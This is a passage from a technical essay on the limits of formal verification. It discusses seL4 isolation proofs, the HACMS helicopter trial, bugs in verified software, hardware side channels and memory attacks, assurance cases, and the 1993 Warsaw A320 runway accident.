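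Unlike the leak in McCullough's example, this failure could be detected without a special theory of secrecy, because a repeated number is visible in a single run. The missing condition is therefore an ordinary safety property. If the encryption's assumption had been written into a contract, someone would have had to prove that the handshake guaranteed it. That proof could still have missed the attack, because the existing handshake proofs did not model retransmission, as Vanhoef notes in slides also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. In a model where message 3 never arrives twice, the device installs each key only once. Universal composability would not have helped with such a model either.

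The first fixes were incomplete. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found that an attacker could still make devices reinstall the key for group traffic by combining handshake messages with those that wake a device from sleep mode. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) wrote that the protocol's interacting mechanisms offer "little hope for modular reasoning". They therefore modelled the mechanisms together and let the attacker exploit repeated numbers. The model reproduced the attack when it left out the countermeasures, and they proved that the keys stay secret when it included them.

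## Using isolation to leave most of a system unverified

Cremers and colleagues had to model WPA2's mechanisms together because each could disturb the others. Engineers who control a system's design can avoid much of this work by preventing most of its components from interacting. If they prove that a component cannot affect a property, they can establish that property without verifying the component's code. A few thousand lines of verified code can then support a claim about a system with millions of unverified lines.

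### Rushby's separation kernel

Around 1980, designers of secure military computers tried to make the kernel enforce one rule everywhere, typically that information may flow only from lower to higher classifications. But ordinary functions broke this rule. For example, a printing program that handles secret files must also delete less-cleared users' files after printing them, which the rule forbids. Designers exempted such programs from the rule. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, objected that nobody knew what to prove about a kernel combined with exempted programs.

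He proposed designing the system as if every component had its own computer, with a few wires between them. A separation kernel then runs all the components on one machine, giving each an environment indistinguishable from its own computer. The kernel is designed without reference to the security policy, which depends on where the wires run and what the connected components do.

Rushby's example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. Its "red" component handles unencrypted data, and its "black" component sends packets to the network. Data goes from red to black through encryption hardware, but packet headers must stay unencrypted, so they go through a bypass. Red's software is too large to verify, so a small program called the censor checks that whatever crosses the bypass looks like a header. The censor is the only security-critical software outside the kernel.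 Red could still leak some data in well-formed headers, and Rushby claims only that a fairly simple censor can reduce this leak to an acceptable rate.

The kernel's proof must show that red and black have no channels besides the permitted ones. Rushby makes this easier by "cutting" the permitted channels. If two components communicate through a shared object *X*, which one writes and the other reads, he replaces *X* with *X*₁ in the sender and with *X*₂ in the receiver. If the components are then completely isolated, *X* was their only channel.

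Complete isolation has two main conditions. When the kernel carries out an operation for red, red's view of the machine must change exactly as it would on a private computer, and black's view must not change. Four more conditions mostly extend these two to input and output devices.

The kernel that Rushby describes took up only about 5,000 words of memory, partly because its designers left out two difficult functions. It did no scheduling, so each component ran until it yielded the processor. It also excluded devices that access memory directly, since they bypass the processor's memory protection.

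### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to an object, such as a thread or a page of memory, with a set of rights to it. A program cannot use an object for which it has no capability. To send a message, for example, component A needs a capability to send to a particular endpoint, and component B needs one to receive from it.

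Several proofs build on each other:

- *Functional correctness.* The kernel's C code refines its abstract specification. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the original proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and had 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. On some processors, a further proof links the C code to the compiled program, so users need not trust the compiler.
- *Authority confinement.* An access policy lists what each component may do to the others. No component ever gains a right that the policy does not give it, whatever the components do.
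- *Integrity.* A component can change only what the policy allows. If A's only right over B is to send it messages, A can change nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and thread state.
- *Confidentiality.* A component learns about another only through permitted flows. The property is intransitive noninterference, which means that a policy can let A influence C through B while forbidding any direct influence. Rushby's censor needs exactly this.

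The kernel also protects availability by never allocating memory on its own. To create a kernel object, a program must supply the memory from its own share, so it cannot use up another program's.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Since then, developers have found defects in unverified configurations, the boot code, and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The proofs have a good record, and the remaining risk lies in these other areas.

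### Starting in the state the theorems assume

Authority confinement prevents rights from spreading, but it does not help if a component starts with a right it should not have. Suppose the start-up code mistakenly gives the camera software a capability to write to the memory that holds the encryption keys. The camera software can then overwrite the keys, even though every theorem about the kernel remains true.

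Such mistakes are easy to make. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* puts the number of kernel objects and capabilities in a drone's mission computer at tens of thousands. Its answer is another chain of refinements:

1. An engineer draws the components and the connections between them in a tool called CAmkES.
2. The tool generates a complete list of the objects and of who holds which capabilities, in a language called capDL. It also generates an Isabelle proof that the list refines the drawing.
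3. An initialiser, the first program to run after the kernel starts, creates those objects and hands out those capabilities. A separate proof shows that it does so correctly.

Handing out few capabilities also limits the damage from flaws that the proofs don't cover. In July 2026, developers fixed a bug that could crash some verified 32-bit Arm versions of the kernel. The bug was in cache operations that the proof assumes are correct. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program could trigger the crash only if it could map and unmap memory in a certain order, and systems built with CAmkES do not give their components the capabilities to do this.

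Confidentiality between groups of threads, called domains, also requires the system to be configured so that domains take turns on the processor according to a fixed timetable. If one domain could hand over its remaining time early, the next could learn something from when its own turn began. Until June 2026, developers had to choose a single timetable for the system's whole lifetime. They can now load different timetables for different phases, such as one with longer turns while virtual machines start up.

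### The state of the proofs in 2026

The proofs differ from one processor to another. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results announced by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification:

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
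| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) with virtual machines | yes | yes | yes, August 2026 | started |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes, June 2026 | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Intel | yes | no | no | no |

The AArch64 result matters to anyone who wants to run an ordinary operating system next to critical software. A talk in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) explains that virtual processors were new to the security proofs. Their contents may stay in physical registers when the kernel switches to another program, so the proof had to rule out leaks through those registers.

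The mixed-criticality configuration lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor by giving each a time budget. In March, Heiser had forecast its proof for 2027, but it came sooner. The proof covers only functional correctness, so no single configuration yet combines time budgets with proofs of integrity and confidentiality.

All of this applies to a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. The verified configurations also leave out the hardware unit that restricts devices' access to memory, although SeKVM's proof covers it. Rushby could exclude devices that access memory directly, but few modern designers can.

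Software other than a kernel can also isolate components. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) verified a sandbox that lets a browser run an untrusted program inside the browser's own address space. Before the program runs, a checker rejects it if it contains any instruction outside an approved list. The proof shows that each approved instruction, when run from any state that satisfies an invariant, never accesses memory outside a 4-gigabyte region and either preserves the invariant or stops the program.

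Sotoudeh and Yedidia stated the invariant in about 20 lines written by hand. A program then went through all 2³² possible Arm instructions and verified each one that the checker accepts. This took about 20 hours on 160 cores for each of two versions of the sandbox. They did not verify the runtime, the code that carries out the sandboxed program's requests to draw on the screen or send packets. A bug in the runtime could still let the sandboxed program escape.

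### The helicopter trial

The best-known test of this approach came from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer flies it, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into partitions. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the design on a quadcopter with the same basic layout. The camera software runs in a Linux virtual machine, and a separate cryptographic component checks every command. Only this component can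 send messages to the driver on the mission computer that connects to the flight computer.

The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stands between the flight computer and the outside world (*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, 2018).

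The attackers had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they spent six weeks on the new system without breaking in. DARPA then gave them access to the camera partition, but they could not get out of it or disrupt anything else. In February 2017, the team repeated the test in flight with people on board. The attacks came from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. (The helicopter used a USB port to store flight data, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).) The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

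DARPA's claim that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition" is too strong. The engineers had no overall proof of the system's security, and they had not verified most of the tool that assembled the final software. At the time, seL4's integrity and confidentiality proofs did not cover virtual machines either. The architecture-level proofs used contracts, for instance to show that the helicopter obeys a ground station only if the station has the right level of authority, but some of the contracts for individual components could rest on testing.

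The trial is still strong evidence, because few systems withstand six weeks of attack by professionals who have the source code. It is weaker evidence that engineers can leave most code unchanged, because they rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines, many of them in Ivory, a language that guarantees memory safety. The helicopter is a better example of leaving code unchanged. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work, and they could leave code that was not critical to security in what Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, calls "legacy" partitions.

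### Four partitions and two channels

A simplified drone shows how much isolation can prove. Its computer has four partitions:

- *Camera* runs Linux and the camera software.
- *Radio* receives messages from the ground.
- *Gate* holds a secret key and checks commands.
- *Flight* controls the motors.

The only permitted channels are one-way, from Radio to Gate and from Gate to Flight. Assume an attacker fully controls Camera and Radio.

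Three properties follow from isolation alone:

1. Camera cannot influence Flight, because no channel leads out of Camera.
2. Radio can influence Flight only through Gate.
3. The attacker cannot learn the key, because no channel leads from Gate or Flight to Camera or Radio.

These properties hold whatever code runs in the four partitions, so nobody has to verify Linux, or even Gate. They also still hold if someone adds a fifth partition without channels, an advantage Rushby calls "preservation of prior properties". seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so the third property holds only if no information leaks that way. The speed at which Gate accepts Radio's messages might leak information to Radio, and researchers at UNSW Sydney are still working on one-way channels that prevent this.

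Isolation does not show that Flight receives only the operator's commands. An attacker in Radio can send Gate anything, and if Gate has a memory error, a malformed message might take it over. Gate therefore needs its own proof. Suppose each command carries a number and a tag computed from the key, the number and the command. Gate's specification is that it forwards a command only if the tag is correct and the number is higher than that of any command it has already forwarded. Then:

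1. If Flight receives a command, Gate sent it, by isolation.
2. The tag was correct and the number was new, by Gate's proof.
3. The attacker does not have the key, by isolation. If nobody can forge a tag without the key, the command came from the ground station.
4. Flight never receives the same command twice, because the numbers always increase.

Without the numbers, an attacker could record a genuine "descend 50 metres" command and replay it three times to bring a drone at 150 metres down to the ground, even if Gate checked every tag correctly.

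Joining Gate's proof to the kernel's also takes work. Gate uses system calls to receive and send messages, so its proof must assume how those calls behave. Engineers at Galois, who verified an Ethernet driver for an seL4 system, replaced the calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. Their proof applies to the real system only if the kernel behaves as the stand-ins do. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) calls this the "Kernel–Userland Gap" and says it urgently needs to be clarified.

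Even a correct Gate does not guarantee other properties. If the operator sends "descend to 0 metres" while the drone is over a lake, Gate forwards the command and the drone sinks. The same happens if a thief sends it from a stolen ground station. Gate could block commands to descend below 30 metres outside a landing area, and engineers could prove that it does, but they would have to think of each kind of harm in advance. For HACMS, Cofer and colleagues deliberately set no such limits, because a military user may have good reason to crash an aircraft. They assumed that every command from an authorised user is legitimate. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens the HACMS approach when engineers use it without run-time monitoring.

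Isolation cannot make Radio deliver anything either. An attacker who controls Radio can discard every "return home" command without violating any of the properties above, because they are all safety properties and delivery is a liveness property. Jamming the radio signal has the same effect. The HACMS engineers could not prevent this, so they required the aircraft to follow a set procedure whenever it loses contact with the ground.

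Flight may also miss its deadlines, because the partitions share a processor as well as memory. Suppose Flight must run for 20 milliseconds in every 100 to keep the drone stable, the figures Heiser uses for a typical control loop. If nothing limits how long Camera runs, it can crash the drone without touching Flight's memory.

Time budgets prevent this only if their total fits within the available time. With limits of 50 milliseconds for Camera, 20 for Radio and 10 for Gate, exactly 20 remain for Flight. But the kernel needs some time to switch between partitions, so Flight can still get too little. A proof that Flight meets its deadlines needs upper bounds on the time taken by each kernel operation and by Flight's own code, and a rule for combining these bounds with the budgets. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* lists such a rule among the group's research aims,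 along with new timing bounds for the current kernel on RISC-V.

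## Assumptions at the edge of the proof

The drone's key stays secret only if the processor, the memory and the start-up code behave as assumed in the kernel's proof. This is the third of the four steps, and a proof assistant cannot check it. Engineers can only write the assumptions down, look for ways each could be false, and test for them.

### What seL4's proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation publishes its list of assumptions. If one is false, the consequences depend on which:

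- *Assembly code.* About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel. If they failed to restore a register when the kernel switched programs, one program could continue with another's data in it.
- *Hardware.* The processor must work as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody may have tampered with it. A single flipped bit in a page table could give one program access to another's memory, which would defeat all the theorems at once.
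- *Cache and TLB management.* If an old address translation stayed in the TLB, a program could go on using a page it had lost, as guest A could in the page-transfer example.
- *Boot code.* About 1,200 lines put the kernel into its initial state. The proofs are inductions that start there, so if that state violates an invariant, they establish nothing about any later state.
- *The kernel's own virtual memory.* The kernel also reaches memory through translation tables. People worked out which conditions make this safe, and Isabelle cannot tell whether they missed one. If they did, a line of C might write somewhere other than where the proof supposes.
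- *Direct memory access.* A network card that writes incoming packets to the wrong address could overwrite the kernel. Drivers for such devices therefore need verification too, while isolation is enough for most others.
- *Side channels.* The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The Foundation says that the last assumption is false, since the model includes the kernel's storage but not timing. Functional correctness and integrity do not need this assumption.

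The proofs also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked them correctly. The Foundation considers the other assumptions much more likely to cause trouble. A reviewer can at least use its list to see where to look: roughly 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code, and the hardware.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how such assumptions fail in practice in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. For more than eight months, the researchers read the code and specifications, checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others, and ran the servers with a test tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious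 errors from the operating system.

They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the operating system | 11 | Verdi crashed when a client's request arrived in several pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |

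Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about networks and disks. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, for example, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. Suppose a client sets a value to 1 and then to 2. If the network repeats the first update, a server may apply it again and change the value back to 1. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

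IronFleet's code filtered out repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. To demonstrate the gap, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to require the filter. An application that relied on the specification alone could make the same payment twice.

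The IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. Because of the fault in the build tool, anyone affected would have seen every program pass, including one with a false assertion.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocol logic, despite looking specifically for them. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users, but their explanation for the difference is convincing. A verified component fails only if its code is wrong and the specification or verifier is also wrong in a way that hides the error, while one mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure. That also makes the shim a good target for testing, and their toolkit, which tests only unverified parts, detected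 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Bugs in newer verified software

Software from the 2020s mostly repeats this pattern. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved that decompressing its own compressed output returns the original data, for anything under a gigabyte. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent attacked the library with about 105 million malformed inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found a crash in the unverified code that reads archive headers and a memory error in the runtime that every compiled Lean program uses.

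The runtime error is an integer overflow. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping data. If a file header gives *n* as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit processor can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Even with a correct runtime, the theorem would not have covered such a file, because it applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send anything.

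Cryptographic libraries with verified code have had bugs in their unverified code and errors in their specifications. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, whose developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code. Most bugs were in about 1,800 lines of unverified C, though the developers twice had to correct a specification. Bhargavan adds that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026), a company that had been in dispute with libcrux's developers, then looked and reported three. One was a wrong rounding constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a post-quantum encryption method.

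By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. One of these put the bytes of a number in the wrong order and caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. The Signal proof assumes that its cryptographic functions are correct. The other four vulnerabilities were in the specifications and proofs. For one of them, the developers had described a multiplication instruction incorrectly and added the description as an axiom, a statement that the proof tool accepts without proof. A proof that uses a false axiom doesn't establish its conclusion, even if the tool checks every other step.

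Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software and is hardly neutral, but the errors are specific enough for others to check. They make it risky to assume that a bug in a verified library must be outside the verified part. This is consistent with the 2017 result, which also included faulty specifications.

### State that the model leaves out

Careful people could have avoided the bugs described so far, but side channels are harder to avoid because they come from how processors achieve their speed. A typical model of a processor includes registers and memory but omits caches, which hold recently used data, and predictors, which guess what a program will do next. Programs cannot read the state of these parts directly, but it affects how long their instructions take.

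Suppose two isolated programs, a Trojan and a spy, take turns on one core. The spy fills the cache with its own data. The Trojan sends a 1 by reading enough of its own memory to push the spy's data out, and a 0 by doing nothing. When the spy runs again, it times its own reads, and slow reads mean 1. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so isolation still holds in the model.

Speculative execution can let an attacker steal data from a program that isn't deliberately leaking it. Suppose a routine reads entry *i* of a ten-entry list only if *i* is less than 10, then uses the value it read, *x*, to choose one of 256 pages to read next. If earlier calls all passed the check, the processor predicts that the next one will too, and starts reading before it has finished the comparison. With *i* = 5,000, it may read a secret byte far outside the list, say 7, and then load data from page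 7. When the comparison fails, the processor discards the results, so the forbidden read doesn't appear in the proof's model, but page 7's data stay in the cache. An attacker who can time reads from all 256 pages finds that page 7 is fast and learns that the secret byte is 7.

Researchers have known of such attacks since 2018, and cloud companies have deployed many countermeasures. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, showed in 2025 that these were not enough. They combined two old weaknesses in Intel processors. The first, L1TF, lets a guest read any data in the cache of the core it is running on. Providers had responded by emptying that cache before a guest runs and by never letting guests that distrust each other share a core at the same time. The second weakness was half of the routine above: code in the hypervisor that could speculatively read a forbidden byte but did not go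 on to reveal it. The attack uses the two threads that such a core can run at once:

1. On one thread, the attacker's guest calls the hypervisor with an index that is out of range. The processor guesses wrongly and loads another customer's data into the core's cache.
2. On the other thread, the attacker reads the data from the cache through L1TF.

On Google's cloud, the attack recovered the private key of a web server in another virtual machine in 25 of 28 attempts and took about 14 hours on average. With heavy traffic from other machines, it succeeded in all ten attempts. Google and AWS had agreed to the tests, and only the researchers' own machines were at risk. On AWS, the same attack obtained only non-sensitive data about the host, because Amazon had removed guests' memory from the hypervisor's address space.

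This is also a failure of composition, because two judgements about safety each relied on the other. Engineers had considered the incomplete routine harmless because other defences stopped attackers from reading the cache, and considered those defences sufficient because the hypervisor seemed unlikely to load anything useful.

Newer processors have fixed L1TF in hardware, but other leaks keep appearing. SecurityWeek reported on VMScape, an attack through the branch predictor that affects all of AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* described leaks between processes that customers can stop only by patching their operating systems and restarting their machines.

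### When the memory itself is hostile

Ordinary isolation protects guests from each other. Confidential computing also protects them from the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff, by encrypting their memory and having the hardware control which software can access each page of memory. The attacker may therefore be someone who can physically open the server.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module and drops chosen writes. Encryption does not detect this, because the old data left in memory still decrypt correctly. The processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, much as the file store could confirm that the answer was yes but not that the policy still allowed access.

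Nearly every software proof assumes that a read returns the last value written. In the page-transfer example, dropping the writes that erase the page would let B read A's 7, even though the code and its proof were correct. The attack on Intel's TDX works similarly, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Trusted firmware prepares a new page table by first filling it with empty entries. The board drops those writes, so entries the attacker left there earlier become part of the table. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address. The board costs less than $200, but the attacker must also control the server's software.

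Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) targets the start-up of AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. A malicious hypervisor reroutes the security processor's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled device. When the security processor tries to initialise its table of page owners, its checks succeed, but the real table in memory remains uninitialised. The boot-code assumption thus fails in a commercial product. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover a confidential machine's data from the processor's cache.

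Manufacturers do not promise to stop all of this. When other researchers read encrypted data from the memory bus in 2025, AMD planned no fix because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. That exclusion is legitimate if customers know about it. A company that trusts its provider's staff loses little, but one that bought the product because it doesn't trust them cannot rely on it.

### Closing the channels

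Cloud companies have several defences besides patching each flaw. One is to keep sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach, as AWS did. Google has since deployed a related method, in which the hypervisor normally runs without access to sensitive data. Another defence is Quarantine, a design discussed by Hertogh and colleagues, in which guests and the hypervisor never run on the same core. This stops every leak that stays within a core, but Quarantine's designers did not report how it performs with more than one virtual machine.

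seL4's developers want a proof that covers timing too. Their approach, time protection, requires the kernel to treat every piece of hidden state in one of two ways, as Sison explains. It can divide the state so that each program has its own part, which works for the large caches that several cores share. Or it can reset the state whenever it switches programs, which is the only choice for the small caches and predictors inside a core.

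Resetting alone isn't enough, because the Trojan can send a message by changing how long the reset takes. Suppose emptying the cache takes 2 microseconds if the Trojan has changed nothing and 9 if it has changed a lot. The spy can read the message by timing when its own turn begins. The kernel must therefore delay the spy's turn until a fixed time after the switch began, say 10 microseconds.

Software cannot do this without hardware help. The x86 and Arm processors that Sison's colleagues examined had no instructions to reset many of the hidden parts, and some channels could not be closed. The group therefore argues for a new contract between hardware and software, in which the manufacturer guarantees that such instructions exist and work. An experimental RISC-V processor developed with ETH Zürich now has them, including one that resets everything inside the core and then waits until a set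 time. The proof that seL4 uses them correctly is still in progress.

As with any contract, someone has to show that the actual chip meets the guarantee. The statement "this instruction resets all state inside the core" is precise enough for a manufacturer to test or prove, unlike "the hardware leaks nothing", which is imprecise and also false.

### How assumptions accumulate

Suppose a guarantee relies on 40 assumptions, each with a 1 percent chance of being false. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, which leaves about a 33 percent chance that at least one is false. Forty is a realistic number. Amazon's proof assumes a correct compiler and a correct processor, each of which combines many smaller assumptions, and the Signal proof relies on a separate description of each machine instruction.

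Independence is itself an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| How the 40 assumptions fail | Chance that at least one is false |
|---|---|
| Never two together | 40% |
| Independently | 33% |
| In four independent groups of ten, each failing as a unit | 4% |
| All together or not at all | 1% |

The first row is the worst case. Adding up the individual chances of failure counts every possible failure at least once, so the total is never too low. This is called the union bound, and it holds however the assumptions are related, so planners don't have to estimate those relationships. Keeping the risk for each of the 40 assumptions below 0.025 percent is enough to keep the total risk below 1 percent.

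Shared causes help a system in which any single failure is fatal, as the table suggests, but they hurt a system with backups. Suppose an attacker has to defeat two barriers, each with a 1 percent chance of failing. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent. If each would fail only because of the same processor flaw, the chance is 1 percent, a hundred times higher. On TDX, the same dropped writes got past both memory encryption and page tables, which look like two separate barriers.

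All these figures depend on the 1 percent, which nobody has measured. A fixed chance makes some sense for a cosmic ray that flips a bit, but attackers look for whichever assumption is false. Once one of them publishes a method, the chance that others can use it rises sharply. However, a false assumption does not always cause harm. The cache bug that could crash seL4 in 2026 had no effect on systems whose programs lacked the capabilities to trigger it.

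### Recording the doubts

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they proved and what they trusted. That would be an improvement, but a list of assumptions does not explain why anyone should believe them. An assurance case gives those reasons in a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and links each one to its evidence.

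Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a demanding version called Assurance 2.0. Every step must include an explanation of why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. The case includes each defeater with its answer, which can have defeaters of its own. Doubts that nobody can resolve stay in the record, and someone has to accept them explicitly. Bloomfield and Rushby allow probabilities, but they first require an argument that would be logically sound if its evidence were accepted.

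Part of such a case for the file store, on a server with one of the older Intel processors, might read:

- *Claim:* no other customer can read the file store's memory through the processor's cache.
- *Doubt:* another guest on the same core could read what the file store left there.
- *Answer:* the hypervisor empties the cache between guests and never runs two customers on one core at the same time.
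- *Doubt about the answer:* the hypervisor shares the core with every guest, and a guest might trick it into loading the file store's data.
- *Answer:* the hypervisor's address space does not contain guests' memory. When Hertogh and colleagues attacked such a system, they obtained no guest data.
- *Remaining doubt:* they did not check whether guest data could leak from other places, such as the buffers for input and output.

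The second doubt was the one that mattered. Linux developers had raised it years before but thought it unlikely that anyone could exploit the problem in practice. An assurance case would have made it clear that no test supported this opinion.

The method works only if people really try to find the doubts. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years.

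## Failures in which every component meets its specification

The Nimrod's safety case missed a physical hazard on the aircraft. Other accidents happen even though the components meet their specifications. Alice's leftover access to the payroll file was a small example. An airliner accident in 1993 and a cloud outage in 2025 followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale.

### The landing at Warsaw

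On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two people died. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the aircraft was in working order.

An A320 has three ways to slow down after landing. Spoilers, which are panels on the wings, destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward, and the wheels have brakes. Reversers can be deadly in flight. In 1991, one that deployed during a climb destroyed a Lauda Air Boeing 767 and killed all 223 people on board. The A320's computers therefore let the pilots use each system only under certain conditions:

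- *Spoilers:* the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- *Reversers:* the shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed.
- *Brakes:* the wheels on both main legs are turning at more than 80 percent of a computed reference speed.

Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew faster than usual. The control tower had reported a light wind from ahead and to the right, but a storm front was passing, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of 18 knots. The limit was 10. The pilot had banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right leg touched first:

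| Seconds after first contact | Metres from the start of the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | right leg touches the runway |
| 4 | 1,113 | pilot has selected full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | left leg touches, and both shock absorbers are compressed |
| 11 | 1,680 | spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

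The aircraft travelled 755 metres without spoilers or reverse thrust after its right landing gear touched down and before its left did. The pilot tried the wheel brakes at once, found they had no effect and asked the other pilot for help. Neither pilot could override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers.

Leyman (1996) estimated the forces in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. Compressing one shock absorber takes 6.3 tonnes, so compressing both takes 12.6 tonnes. When the nose wheel touched down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, which was too little to compress both shock absorbers even if both legs had been on the ground. The aircraft had to slow to about 143 knots before the load on the wheels was large enough. The wheel-speed condition failed too, because the tyres were sliding on a film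 of water instead of turning normally.

Leyman also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different. The runway was 2,800 metres long.

| Change | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Braking starts once one main leg and the nose wheel are down, as on the A330 | 2,745 m |
| Tyres do not slide on the water | about 2,350 m |
| Speed and tailwind at the limits in Lufthansa's manual, wings level | 2,225 m |

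The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and said the aircraft's design and gaps in the manual had also affected their actions. Leyman thinks it is pointless to single out one cause. His calculations support this view, since they indicate that each of the three changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, but they rely partly on aerodynamic values he had to estimate.

He also found that Lufthansa's approach procedure was poorly matched to the braking logic, neither of which the crew controlled. The braking logic worked at speeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots when they expected wind shear, which left a margin of only 3 knots for gusts. Airbus's own manual allowed 15. In contract terms, the braking logic assumed a maximum landing speed that the airline's procedure barely guaranteed. On the day of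 the accident, the aircraft was 29 knots above normal as it came in over the runway.

A proof that the aircraft's computers followed their specification would have succeeded. The specification required the spoilers and reversers to stay off until the sensors indicated a landing. Stopping safely also depended on a separate property, that they come on promptly once the aircraft was on the runway.

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the crew manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation. He recommends separate names for a fact and what the sensors report, such as "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown". If both have the same name, someone can prove that the spoilers extend at touchdown without noticing that the aircraft may be on the runway while the computer still treats it as airborne. With two names, the proof needs the assumption that the sensors detect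 every touchdown promptly, and an engineer can ask whether that is true on a flooded runway.

### Leveson's hazard analysis and Rushby's alternative

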